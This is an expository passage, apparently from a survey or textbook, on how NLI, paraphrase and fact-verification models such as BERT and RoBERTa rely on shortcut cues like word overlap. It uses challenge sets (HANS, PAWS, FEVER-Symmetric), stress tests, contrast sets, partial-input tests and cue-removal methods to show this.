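BERT narrowed the gap but did not close it. BERT-base, the smaller version, scored 80.9% on the hard part of SNLI in experiments from *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2020). For MNLI, *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that BERT-base scored 84.5% on the development set and 77.0% on the hard part.

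### HANS

The hard part of SNLI mixes many cues. A challenge set is a test set built around one cue, so that a model following that cue must fail on a known part of the set. The best-known challenge set for NLI is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), by McCoy and colleagues, which uses shared vocabulary as its cue.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models had learned one or more of three shortcuts, which they call heuristics. All three lead a model to predict "entailment", and MNLI's training set contains far more pairs that fit them than contradict them.

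| Shortcut | The premise entails... | Pair where this is right | Pair where this is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made from its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken stretch of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
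| Constituent | any complete phrase in its parse tree | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

Each shortcut is a special case of the one above it. A complete phrase from the premise is also an unbroken stretch of words, and any such stretch uses only words from the premise. To keep the three separate, McCoy and colleagues made sure that no lexical-overlap pair also fell under the subsequence or constituent rule, and that no subsequence pair fell under the constituent rule.

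The pairs in HANS come from templates, which are sentence patterns with slots. One subsequence template has the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" and the hypothesis "The N₂ V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. Each of the three shortcuts has five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. Each of the 30 templates produces 1,000 pairs, so HANS has 30,000 pairs, and the premise entails the hypothesis in half of them.

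Two controls on the vocabulary rule out easier explanations for a model's answers. First, nearly all the nouns name people, and any of them can plausibly be the subject or object of the verbs. Otherwise, the set might pair "The student read the book" with the hypothesis "The book read the student", which a model could reject because books don't read. Second, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each construction that the templates need. To recognize that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", for example, a model must have learned that a whole clause can follow "believed".

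HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction is often unclear for these sentences. If the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, which suggests "neutral". But someone who says that the judge helped the actor usually implies that the actor didn't help the judge, which suggests "contradiction". MNLI models choose among three labels, so McCoy and colleagues counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. Adding the probabilities of those two labels before choosing a label made little difference, because the models almost always gave one label more than half of the probability.

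They trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS:

| Model | MNLI test set | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
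| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models labeled almost every pair "entailment". This was almost unavoidable for the bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, but ESIM scored no better. SPINN, which builds sentences up from their grammatical phrases, did a little better on pairs where the hypothesis is not a phrase of the premise, or is a phrase inside a clause that need not be true.

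BERT's scores vary a great deal between templates. It got 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It also got 0% on passives, such as the premise "The senators were helped by the managers" with the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers". It got 39% on conjunctions, such as the premise "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with the hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor".

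The 39% is less impressive next to BERT's results on the entailed conjunctions. BERT answered "entailment" for only 77% of those, its lowest score for any entailed template, and for 61% of the non-entailed ones. It could partly tell them apart, but part of the 39% comes from answering "entailment" less often for conjunctions in general.

BERT did better on clauses that follow words like "if" and "unless". It rejected about half of the hypotheses taken from such clauses and accepted all of those taken from clauses after words like "because". But it never rejected a hypothesis taken from the main clause of an "if" or "unless" sentence, such as "The lawyer danced" from "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced".

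### Hard pairs or misleading pairs?

One objection is that HANS might simply be difficult. People misread some of its sentences too. In "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager", for example, readers at first think the actors presented the professors. McCoy and colleagues cite a psychology experiment that used a similar sentence, "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some participants said afterwards that Jerry had played the violin.

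To measure how hard HANS is for people, McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of its pairs to Mechanical Turk workers and to three linguists who didn't know the project. The linguists averaged 97% accuracy. The crowd workers averaged 76%, compared with the 92% that McCoy and colleagues cite for similar workers on MNLI. The 76% comes from 95 workers, after McCoy and colleagues excluded another 105 who missed at least one of ten very easy control questions. So HANS is harder than MNLI for untrained people who answer quickly.

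The crowd workers did about equally well on both kinds of pair, getting 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs right, whereas BERT got about 97% and 12%. If difficulty were the only problem, BERT's scores should be closer to those of random guessing. Picking one of the three labels at random would get 33% of the entailed pairs and 67% of the non-entailed ones right, since two of the three labels count as non-entailment. A score near 100% on one half and near zero on the other requires a consistent rule. The pairs are also within BERT's abilities, as it got nearly all of them right once McCoy and colleagues had added similar pairs to its training data.

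A single overall score hides this pattern. Because the two halves of HANS are the same size, the overall score is the plain average

$$\text{overall} = \frac{\text{accuracy on entailed} + \text{accuracy on non-entailed}}{2}.$$

Li and colleagues report that BERT-base scores 62.4% on HANS. A model could get that score with 98% on the entailed half and 26.8% on the non-entailed half, which would mean it still follows the overlap cue most of the time, or with 62.4% on both halves, which would mean it is just not very accurate. Similarly, a model that always answers "entailment" and one that guesses at random both score 50%.

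Breaking the score down by shortcut doesn't solve the problem. *Mind the Trade-off* reports 72.4% for BERT-base on lexical overlap, 52.7% on subsequences and 57.9% on constituents, but each of those figures still averages over both labels. (These scores are higher than BERT's in the original study, which average 55%. Training runs of the same model can differ by several points on HANS.)

### PAWS: the same words in a different order

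Shared words are a cue in duplicate-question detection too. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but ask for different things. Pairs like this are rare in QQP. *PAWS: Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) reports that about 1,000 QQP pairs have identical words in a different order, and 80% of those are duplicates. Training on QQP therefore gives a model little evidence that word order matters.

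PAWS builds the missing kind of pair from real sentences. A program tags every word in a question with its part of speech, or with "person", "location" or "organization" if it is a name. It then reorders the words but keeps the sequence of tags the same, so a location can swap only with another location and an adjective only with another adjective. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?" A language model scores the candidates, and the program keeps the best one only if it is nearly as probable as the original. About 3% of the source questions yielded a usable pair.

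Annotators first read each new sentence by itself and accepted, corrected or rejected it, and 88% of the sentences passed. Five raters then judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. Zhang, Baldridge and He kept only the pairs on which at least four raters agreed, which left 12,665 pairs based on Quora questions.

Swapping words usually changes the meaning, so only 31.3% of the Quora pairs are paraphrases. PAWS also has a part based on Wikipedia sentences, where 44.2% of the pairs are paraphrases. For that part, a program translated sentences into German and back, which tends to reorder words without changing the meaning. The translation systems handled Quora's questions poorly, so the Quora part was built without this step and stayed unbalanced.

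Six models trained on QQP scored between 83.2% and 90.5% on the QQP test set, but between 29.0% and 38.9% on 677 held-out Quora pairs from PAWS. BERT was the best of the six on QQP, but it scored 33.5% on PAWS, practically the same as the bag-of-words model of Parikh and colleagues (33.3%).

Answering "duplicate" every time would score 31.3% on PAWS, and answering "not duplicate" every time would score 68.7%. *Mind the Trade-off* reports accuracy on each class separately, averaged over five runs of BERT-base. On QQP, BERT correctly classified 88.4% of duplicates and 92.5% of non-duplicates. On PAWS, it correctly classified 96.9% of duplicates but only 9.8% of non-duplicates, labelling the rest as duplicates.

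The overall PAWS score depends heavily on the share of duplicates in the test set. If its accuracy on each class stayed the same, BERT would score about 37% on a set with 31.3% duplicates and 88% on a set with 90% duplicates.

### FEVER-Symmetric: every claim with both labels

For fact verification, Schuster and colleagues built a test set on which give-away phrases in the claim, such as "did not", are no help. They took an existing claim and its evidence, and wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that stand in the same relation but state a contrary fact. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs:

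| | Evidence: Roth is an English actor and director | Evidence: Roth is an American actor and director |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor** | supports (original pair) | refutes |
| **Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor** | refutes | supports |

Each claim now appears once with "supports" and once with "refutes", and so does each piece of evidence, so every word or phrase in the claims has $p(\text{label} \mid \text{phrase}) = 0.5$. A model that reads only the claim must give the same answer both times, so it can't get more than half of the pairs right. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* reports that on ordinary FEVER data without the "not enough info" claims, RoBERTa got 79.1% from the claim alone and 92.2% with the evidence.

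The evidence can now also be false. Tim Roth is English, so a model that answered from stored knowledge about him would get the pairs in the right-hand column wrong.

In FEVER-Symmetric, neither sentence alone predicts the label, but the overlap between the two sentences still can. In the Roth example, the label is "supports" exactly when the same nationality appears in both sentences. A model could label all four pairs correctly by checking for that shared word, so a good score on FEVER-Symmetric would not rule out a shortcut based on overlap.

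The full set has 956 pairs, made from 239 originals. Two people labelled a sample of 285 and agreed with the intended label in 94% of cases. Schuster and colleagues then tested three models trained on FEVER:

| Model | FEVER development set | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN (an extended ESIM) | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

Both columns leave out "not enough info" pairs. Schuster and colleagues chose the original pairs from those that NSMN labelled correctly, which gave NSMN an unusual advantage and disadvantage.

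The right-hand column covers only the newly generated pairs, so each group has three pairs. A claim-only model that would have been right about the original pair must be wrong when the same claim appears with the new evidence. It gets one of the other two pairs right, so it scores one in three. The models' scores of 56% to 59% therefore exceed what they could get from the claims alone by more than a comparison with 50% suggests. They were using the evidence, though not nearly as well as their scores on FEVER imply.

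### How much accuracy ordinary training loses

Li and colleagues report results for one model, BERT-base, on all three tasks. The last column of the table below gives the score of a model that only follows the cue.

| Training data | Ordinary test | Challenge set | Score there | Drop in points | Following the cue only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5% | MNLI-hard | 77.0% | 7.5 | 0% |
| MNLI | 84.5% | HANS | 62.4% | 22.1 | 50% |
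| FEVER | 85.6% | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 55.1% | 30.5 | 50% or less |
| FEVER | 85.6% | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | 63.1% | 22.5 | 50% or less |
| QQP | 91.0% | PAWS | 33.5% | 57.5 | 31% |

The drops don't show which tasks make BERT rely most on cues. Some of the difference between them comes from the share of pairs where the cue misleads, which is half in HANS and more than two thirds in the Quora part of PAWS. Comparing a model's score with the last column is more informative. On PAWS, BERT scores barely above a model that labels every pair a duplicate, whereas on MNLI-hard it scores far above one that reads only the hypothesis.

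Some of the BERT figures in the 2025 comparison were probably taken from earlier papers. The 33.5% on PAWS is the figure Zhang, Baldridge and He published in 2019. The 85.6% and 55.1% for fact verification match, after rounding, those in *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020). Independent runs do give similar results. *Mind the Trade-off* reports 57.9% and 64.4% on the two versions of FEVER-Symmetric.

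### Stress tests

Unlike HANS, which started from a hypothesis about what models might have learned, the tests in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) started from actual mistakes. Naik and colleagues read 100 matched MNLI pairs that a leading model got wrong. They attributed 29 of the errors to word overlap and 13 to negation, and found no visible cause for another 26. They then wrote programs to generate many pairs with the most common problems that a program could reproduce.

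Some of their tests append a statement that is always true. If the premise entails the hypothesis, it also entails the hypothesis followed by "and true is true", so adding the phrase lowers the share of words in common without changing the label. The table lists the tests with scores for the stacked LSTM whose mistakes Naik and colleagues had studied, and with later scores for BERT-base from Zhou and colleagues.

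| Test | Change to the pair | Stacked LSTM (2018) | BERT-base (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged MNLI | none | 74.2% | 85.1% |
| Antonymy | hypothesis is the premise with one word replaced by its opposite | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| Numerical reasoning | a number changed, or "more than" or "less than" added | 21.2% | 41.1% |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 47.2% | 59.9% |
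| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 39.5% | 55.5% |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added to the premise five times | 48.2% | 81.9% |
| Spelling | one misspelt word in the hypothesis | 51.1% | 77.3% |

The antonym results are consistent with those from HANS. The premise and hypothesis in each antonym pair differ by a single word, and every pair is meant to be a contradiction. On average, 86% of the models' errors on the matched pairs were "entailment".

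In the negation test, Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true" to see whether models had learned to associate "not" with contradiction. If they had, many of their wrong answers should have been "contradiction". Those errors did not increase, but the models wrongly answered "neutral" more often. This is probably because the extra words reduced the overlap between the sentences, which affected the models' answers more than the word "not" did. A fall in accuracy shows that a change to the input disrupted a model's predictions, but identifying the cue responsible requires checking which wrong labels the model gave.

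The added phrases are also strange English. Naik and colleagues checked whether the phrases confuse people. Annotators' labels agreed with the gold labels for 91% of the word-overlap pairs and 85% of the length-mismatch pairs, which is about the usual level for MNLI.

### Replacing a single word

*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) introduces a test set with even smaller changes. Each premise comes from SNLI's training set, and the hypothesis is the same sentence with one word or short phrase replaced. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" becomes "The man is holding an electric guitar", which counts as a contradiction because SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same scene. Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training data, so a model trained on SNLI can't fail because a word is new to it.

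Three crowd workers checked each pair. People find the final 8,193 pairs easier than SNLI, with an estimated accuracy of 94.1% compared with 87.7%. But three models trained on SNLI scored 22 to 33 percentage points lower on these pairs than on SNLI. ESIM fell from 87.9% to 65.6%, and the bag-of-words model from 84.7% to 51.9%.

About 87% of the pairs are contradictions, so always answering "contradiction" would have scored higher than all three models. The models did very well on synonyms, where the answer is "entailment" (ESIM got 99.7%), but Glockner and colleagues attribute this to the high overlap between the sentences rather than to knowledge of synonyms.

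For contradictions, ESIM's accuracy depended on how often it had seen the same two words in contradictory training pairs:

| Contradictory training pairs with the same two words | 0 | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM's accuracy | 40.2% | 70.6% | 91.4% | 92.1% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

ESIM got 96% of colour swaps right but only 3% of planet swaps, because its training sentences describe photographs and so mention colours often and planets rarely. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to expose weaknesses in NLI, notes that a poor result on a stress test can mean either that the training data lacks the relevant examples or that the model can't learn from them. ESIM's results suggest that the training data lacked the examples.

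Pretraining seems to have supplied most of the missing knowledge of word meanings. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, BERT-base scored 95.3% on the same test set but averaged only 61.6% on HANS, so the ability to distinguish words such as "saxophone" and "guitar" did little to reduce its reliance on word overlap.

### From templates to naturally occurring text

Templates are good for finding out what rule a model follows. "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" differ only in word order, so a model that labels this pair an entailment is probably relying on word overlap. Naturally occurring pairs are seldom as easy to interpret, because the ones with high overlap may also be longer, rarer or more ambiguous.

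It is less clear how far the results carry over to other sentences. McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on a second artificial set, which used different vocabulary and included comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, that HANS doesn't contain. BERT again got 100% of the entailed pairs right, and between 26% and 28% of the non-entailed pairs. The HANS result therefore probably doesn't depend on the particular templates, though the second set is artificial too.

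The thirty thousand pairs in HANS also provide less evidence than thirty thousand unrelated pairs would. Zhou and colleagues tracked BERT's predictions during training and found that answers to pairs from the same HANS template tend to change together, while predictions on MNLI pairs were much less correlated. HANS is therefore closer to thirty questions, each asked a thousand times. Results on test sets drawn from natural sources were generally steadier, and they recommend making challenge sets more varied in vocabulary and grammar.

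A challenge set also can't show how many mistakes a model will make in use, because its designers decide how common the misleading pairs are. Suppose a model gets 27% of non-entailed, high-overlap pairs right. If such pairs make up 1% of an application's inputs, the errors on them lower its accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points. If they make up 30%, the loss is about 22 points. Checking a summary against its source is probably closer to the second case, because a summary reuses many of the source's words even when it gets the facts wrong. *Mind the Trade-off* mentions that this weakness has held back the use of such models to rank machine-written summaries by correctness.

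Misleading pairs occur naturally. One MNLI premise says that top Enron executives were free to exercise their stock options, and its hypothesis stops at "free to exercise". Changing facts can also create misleading pairs. Schuster and colleagues point out that the claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true until July 2019, when the tennis player Simona Halep won it. A model that treats "failed to" as a sign of "refutes" would have been wrong before the final and right after it. According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), the VitaminC dataset was prompted by similar changes in Wikipedia's evidence over time. It pairs a claim with two similarly worded pieces of evidence, one that supports it and one that contradicts it.

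## Establishing that the cue is the cause, and why training settles on it

A model may not be following a cue even if the cue is present in its training data and the model scores low on a challenge set. In the HANS pair with the premise "The senator near the lawyer danced" and the hypothesis "The lawyer danced", all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise, but the hypothesis is also very short and contains no negation. A model could have learned to associate any of these features with entailment. Hypothesis-only scores don't prove that the full model follows a cue either, since it may not use the same cues as a model that sees only the hypothesis.

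Researchers can get better evidence that a cue causes a model's answer by changing one thing about a sentence pair and checking how the answer changes. A model that follows the cue will keep its old answer when an edit changes the correct label but leaves the cue in place. It will also become less confident when an edit removes the cue but keeps the correct label, even though its answer is still right.

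### Edits that change the label

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed adding contrast sets to ordinary test sets. A contrast set is a small group of examples made by slightly editing one test example, usually so that the correct label changes. Formally, it is a sample of the correctly labelled inputs within some distance $\epsilon$ of the original. Nobody has a good measure of distance between sentences, so experts on the task decide what counts as a small edit. They write the edits without consulting a model so that the set doesn't reflect that model's weaknesses.

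One of their ten datasets, PERSPECTRUM, pairs a claim with an opinion and asks whether the opinion is for or against the claim. In one example, the claim is that pupils should wear uniforms at school, and the opinion that uniforms emphasise social divisions is labelled "against". If the claim is changed to say that uniforms should be banned, the label becomes "for", although nearly all the words stay the same.

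A model's contrast consistency is the share of sets in which it gets every example right, including the original. On PERSPECTRUM, RoBERTa scored 90.3% on the original test set, 85.7% on 217 edited examples and 78.8% on consistency. These figures give a rough idea of how often the edit failed to change the model's answer. The two error rates add up to 24.0%, but only 21.2% of sets contain an error. If the 217 originals are typical of the test set, the model therefore got both examples wrong in about 3% of sets and exactly one wrong in about 18%. Because the original and edited examples have opposite labels, getting exactly one wrong means giving the same answer to both.

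The edited examples were not much harder for people. Members of the research team who had not written the edits scored 91.5% on the PERSPECTRUM originals and 90.3% on the edited versions. Most edits took one to three minutes, so one person could write 1,000 in about a week.

None of the ten datasets is an NLI dataset, though BoolQ, which pairs a passage with a yes-or-no question, is fairly similar. RoBERTa scored 86.1% on BoolQ's original test set and 71.1% on its contrast set. Gardner and colleagues also point out that contrast sets can show that a model has misplaced the boundary between labels, but not that it has learned the boundary correctly, since a model that gets a few edits right may still get the next one wrong. A wrong answer also doesn't identify the cue that caused it.

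### Does the model use the premise?

For NLI, the obvious edit is to change the premise and keep the hypothesis, including its give-away words. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, did this by hand for 300 SNLI test pairs. They chose pairs that a simple model had labelled correctly, using either the hypothesis alone or a bag of words from both sentences. These pairs are the most likely to contain a usable cue.

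One of their hypotheses is "A girl debates eating at a certain restaurant". In the original premise, a girl in a yellow dress looks at a restaurant building, and the pair is neutral. In the edited premise she is enjoying some food at her favourite restaurant, which makes it a contradiction. Srikanth and Rudinger wrote 50 edits for each of the six possible changes of label and tested a RoBERTa model that they had trained on ordinary SNLI data:

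| Original label | Edited to entailment | Edited to neutral | Edited to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

A model that labelled the original pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone would score zero on the edited ones. RoBERTa averaged 73%, so it was using the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning that full models might ignore the premise, but doesn't establish that they do.

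The 42% accuracy on pairs edited from neutral to entailment is a large exception. RoBERTa had no general difficulty recognising entailment after an edit, since it got 90% right when the pair had been a contradiction. The problem seems to be the hypotheses that workers wrote to be neutral. These tend to contain added details and reasons, and RoBERTa may have kept treating such details as unsupported even when the new premise supported them. Each figure is based on only 50 pairs, but a difference of 48 points is too large to be sampling error.

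Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced the hand-written edits with something a program can do. They took pairs that a model had labelled "entailment" or "contradiction" and swapped in a premise from another pair at random. "The other men were shuffled around" might now follow "The dog barked". The right answer is then almost always "neutral", and it was in all 50 of the MNLI pairs they checked by hand. Their score is the percentage of pairs on which the model changes its answer. (Deleting the premise would be simpler, but no training pair lacks a premise, so the model might behave oddly for that reason alone.)

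When the premise was made unrelated to the hypothesis, twelve models trained on MNLI changed their answers on between 46.9% and 81.8% of pairs. BERT-base changed its answer on 74.6%, so it kept about a quarter of its answers. On RTE, a much smaller inference dataset with two labels, every model that had learned the task changed its answer on at least 97% of pairs. Larger models did not reliably do better on MNLI, where BERT-large changed its answer on 64.3%.

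This result is less reassuring than the one for SNLI, but the two tests aren't directly comparable because a random premise is a more unusual input than a carefully edited one. Elazar and colleagues could not run their test on SNLI. Its captions mention a man or a woman so often that two random sentences can seem to be about the same person, and "neutral" was the right label for only 70% of the swapped pairs they checked. Both studies still found models that use the premise most of the time but not always.

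The swap test also supports the point about hypothesis-only scores. On three reading-comprehension datasets, classifiers given only part of the input scored far above the baseline, yet full models changed more than 95% of their answers when part of the input changed. Where the partial-input score was within ten points of the baseline, full models nearly always passed the swap test. A low partial-input score is therefore some reassurance that full models use both parts of the input, but a high score is little evidence of whether they do.

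Models that rely on word overlap can pass the swap test. A random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so such a model will drop its "entailment" answer for the wrong reason. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend reporting the test alongside others such as HANS.

### Attribution

Another approach leaves the pair alone and asks which words contributed most to the model's answer. Feature attribution methods give each word a score for its contribution. A common one, Integrated Gradients, starts from a blank input $x'$, moves in small steps to the real input $x$, and adds up how strongly the output $f$ responds to each feature along the way:

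$$\psi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

*Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies that used attribution to look for shortcuts. On NLI pairs, negations and function words in the hypothesis had high attribution scores in BERT-like models. A related technique, instance attribution, identifies the training examples that most influenced an answer. These examples shared the test pair's superficial features, such as high overlap between premise and hypothesis.

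Attribution can suggest cues that nobody had thought of, but it is weak evidence of a shortcut. "Not" should get a high score whether the model treats it as a sign of contradiction or compares the sentences properly. Word overlap is a relation between the two sentences, so scores for single words don't show whether "lawyer" mattered because of its meaning or because it appears in both.

Comparing attributions across datasets could help separate cues from real evidence, since a cue should matter in one dataset and not in another. But, as *UNMASK* points out, this requires a dataset without the cue, and NLI datasets that share an annotation procedure tend to share cues.

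### Proposing cues automatically and testing them by removal

UNMASK (August 2026) is a four-step method that searches for cues and tests whether a particular model depends on them. It has been applied to BERT-base and RoBERTa-base models trained on MNLI.

First, GPT-4o reads 5,000 MNLI pairs in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It must write each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any pair, such as a check for "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the pattern's description. The MNLI run produced 625 proposals, and removing faulty and duplicate ones left 172.

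A pattern must then be significantly associated with one label, after correction for the number of tests, on 70% of the pairs and again on the other 30%. Its odds ratio must be at least 1.5, meaning that the odds of the label are at least 1.5 times as high with the pattern as without it. The ten best-scoring patterns go on to the next step.

The third step checks the trained model on cue-conflicting pairs. If a pattern is associated with contradiction, the program collects pairs that have the pattern but are not contradictions. It then tests whether the model calls these "contradiction" more often than it does comparable pairs without the pattern. All ten patterns passed on both models, but the result is still a correlation, because pairs with the pattern may differ in other ways.

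The last step therefore removes the pattern. GPT-4o rewrites a pair so that the pattern disappears and the relation between the sentences stays the same. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B judges whether the label still holds. For each accepted edit, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta p = p(\text{label} \mid \text{edited pair}) - p(\text{label} \mid \text{original pair}),$$

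where the label is the one associated with the pattern. A pattern counts as verified if the average $\Delta p$ is a fall of more than three percentage points and is significant at the 0.01 level.

In one example, the original premise is that all of Nepal's Indian-style tower temples are Hindu, and that temples of both religions may take the pagoda form. The original hypothesis is that neither may do so because "no one knows this construction style". The rewritten hypothesis is that they cannot, because the style is unknown. It still contradicts the premise but no longer contains "neither", "nor" or "no one".

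Nine of the ten patterns passed on BERT and six passed on RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs. The table shows eight of the patterns. The falls it lists are averages over the three runs and appear to be for BERT, because RoBERTa's falls were below three points for the patterns that only BERT used.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Fall in probability (points) | Edited pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
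|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 | 106 | verified | verified |
| More than half of the shorter sentence's words shared | entailment | 3.2 | 13.2 | 188 | verified | verified |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 | 93 | verified | verified |
| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 | 421 | verified | verified |
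| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 | 78 | verified | no |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.4 | 6.7 | 75 | verified | no |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.1 | 10.1 | 47 | verified | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 | 27 | no | no |

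The bottom row has the highest odds ratio, and *UNMASK* presents it as proof that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it, but the evidence is thin. The average fall was larger than for two patterns that passed, but only 27 edited pairs were available, and the chance of detecting an effect of the observed size was about one in three. The test therefore leaves the pattern unverified but doesn't show that the model ignores it. The evidence for a real difference between the two models is stronger, at least for the fifth row. With 78 pairs, RoBERTa showed no sign of an effect (p = 0.91), while BERT showed a clear one on the same edits.

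The sizes of the falls are less certain than their existence. An edit that removes one pattern often removes others, and the Nepal rewrite removed four. To remove the pattern "more than two shared words", GPT-4o has to paraphrase most of the sentence, which may simply make the entailment harder to see. Some edits may also change the correct label. A person who checked 50 accepted NLI edits found that five had softened the meaning, for example from "never" to "rarely". If the correct label had changed in a tenth of the pairs, a perfect model would show an average fall of up to ten points without using any cue.

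That can't be the whole explanation, because RoBERTa would then have shown a fall on every pattern. The method also found nothing in two sets of film reviews. Words such as "excellent" predicted the label there, but rewriting reviews to remove those words and keep the opinion changed the model's probabilities by less than one point on average.

The method can't find cues of style or topic, because every pattern has to be a short piece of code. But a complete run on MNLI cost less than ten dollars in language model fees.

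### Low overlap as a cue for non-entailment

The overlap patterns in that table are either present or absent, but overlap is a matter of degree. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, defined it as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. They sorted all of SNLI by overlap and tested BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI, treating neutral and contradiction as a single label. BERT's accuracy was:

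| Overlap | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 60–80% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| 40–60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| 20–40% | 64.5% | 95.1% |
| Above 0, below 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% |

The bias that HANS measures appears almost entirely in the first row of the table. When even one or two of the hypothesis's words were missing from the premise, BERT got most non-entailed pairs right. Further down the table, BERT makes the opposite error and misses nearly half of the entailments whose hypotheses share few words with the premise. For instance, it might judge that "A couple sits in the grass" does not entail "People are outside". Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse bias. It covers a wider range of overlap than the bias HANS measures, and three mitigations that raised accuracy on the non-entailed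 half of HANS did little to reduce it.

These accuracies come from existing pairs rather than edited ones, so they have the weakness described at the start of this section. Entailments with few shared words may be harder because the model has to know that a couple are people and that grass is usually outside. RoBERTa did better on them (68.6% in the second-lowest row), which fits either explanation. The table does show that a model that stops answering "entailment" on high-overlap pairs hasn't necessarily stopped using overlap.

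### What the training data rewards

One reason a model would learn the overlap rule is that the rule is nearly always right on the training data. McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs that fit and that contradict each of their three shortcuts. The counts for the broader shortcuts include those for the narrower ones.

| Shortcut | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
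| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

On pairs where every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, always answering "entailment" is right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can keep the first shortcut and handle these exceptions with a second, answering "contradiction" when only the premise contains a negation. If the second shortcut caused no new mistakes, the two together would be right on about 95% of all pairs with this word overlap.

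That leaves 128 of the 392,702 training pairs that reward the model for using sentence structure. Getting all 128 wrong would lower its training accuracy by 0.03 percentage points.

McCoy and colleagues then asked whether the architecture could be the cause instead. It plainly is for the bag-of-words model, which can't represent word order. For BERT, they argue that the data matters more. Earlier tests had shown that the same BERT model was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Yet after training on MNLI, it scored 0% on HANS pairs that swap the two. Fine-tuning on a comparatively small dataset is unlikely to have erased the grammatical information BERT had learned. More probably, the MNLI examples didn't make it clear that this information matters for entailment. BERT's success once similar pairs were in its training data also supports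 this explanation.

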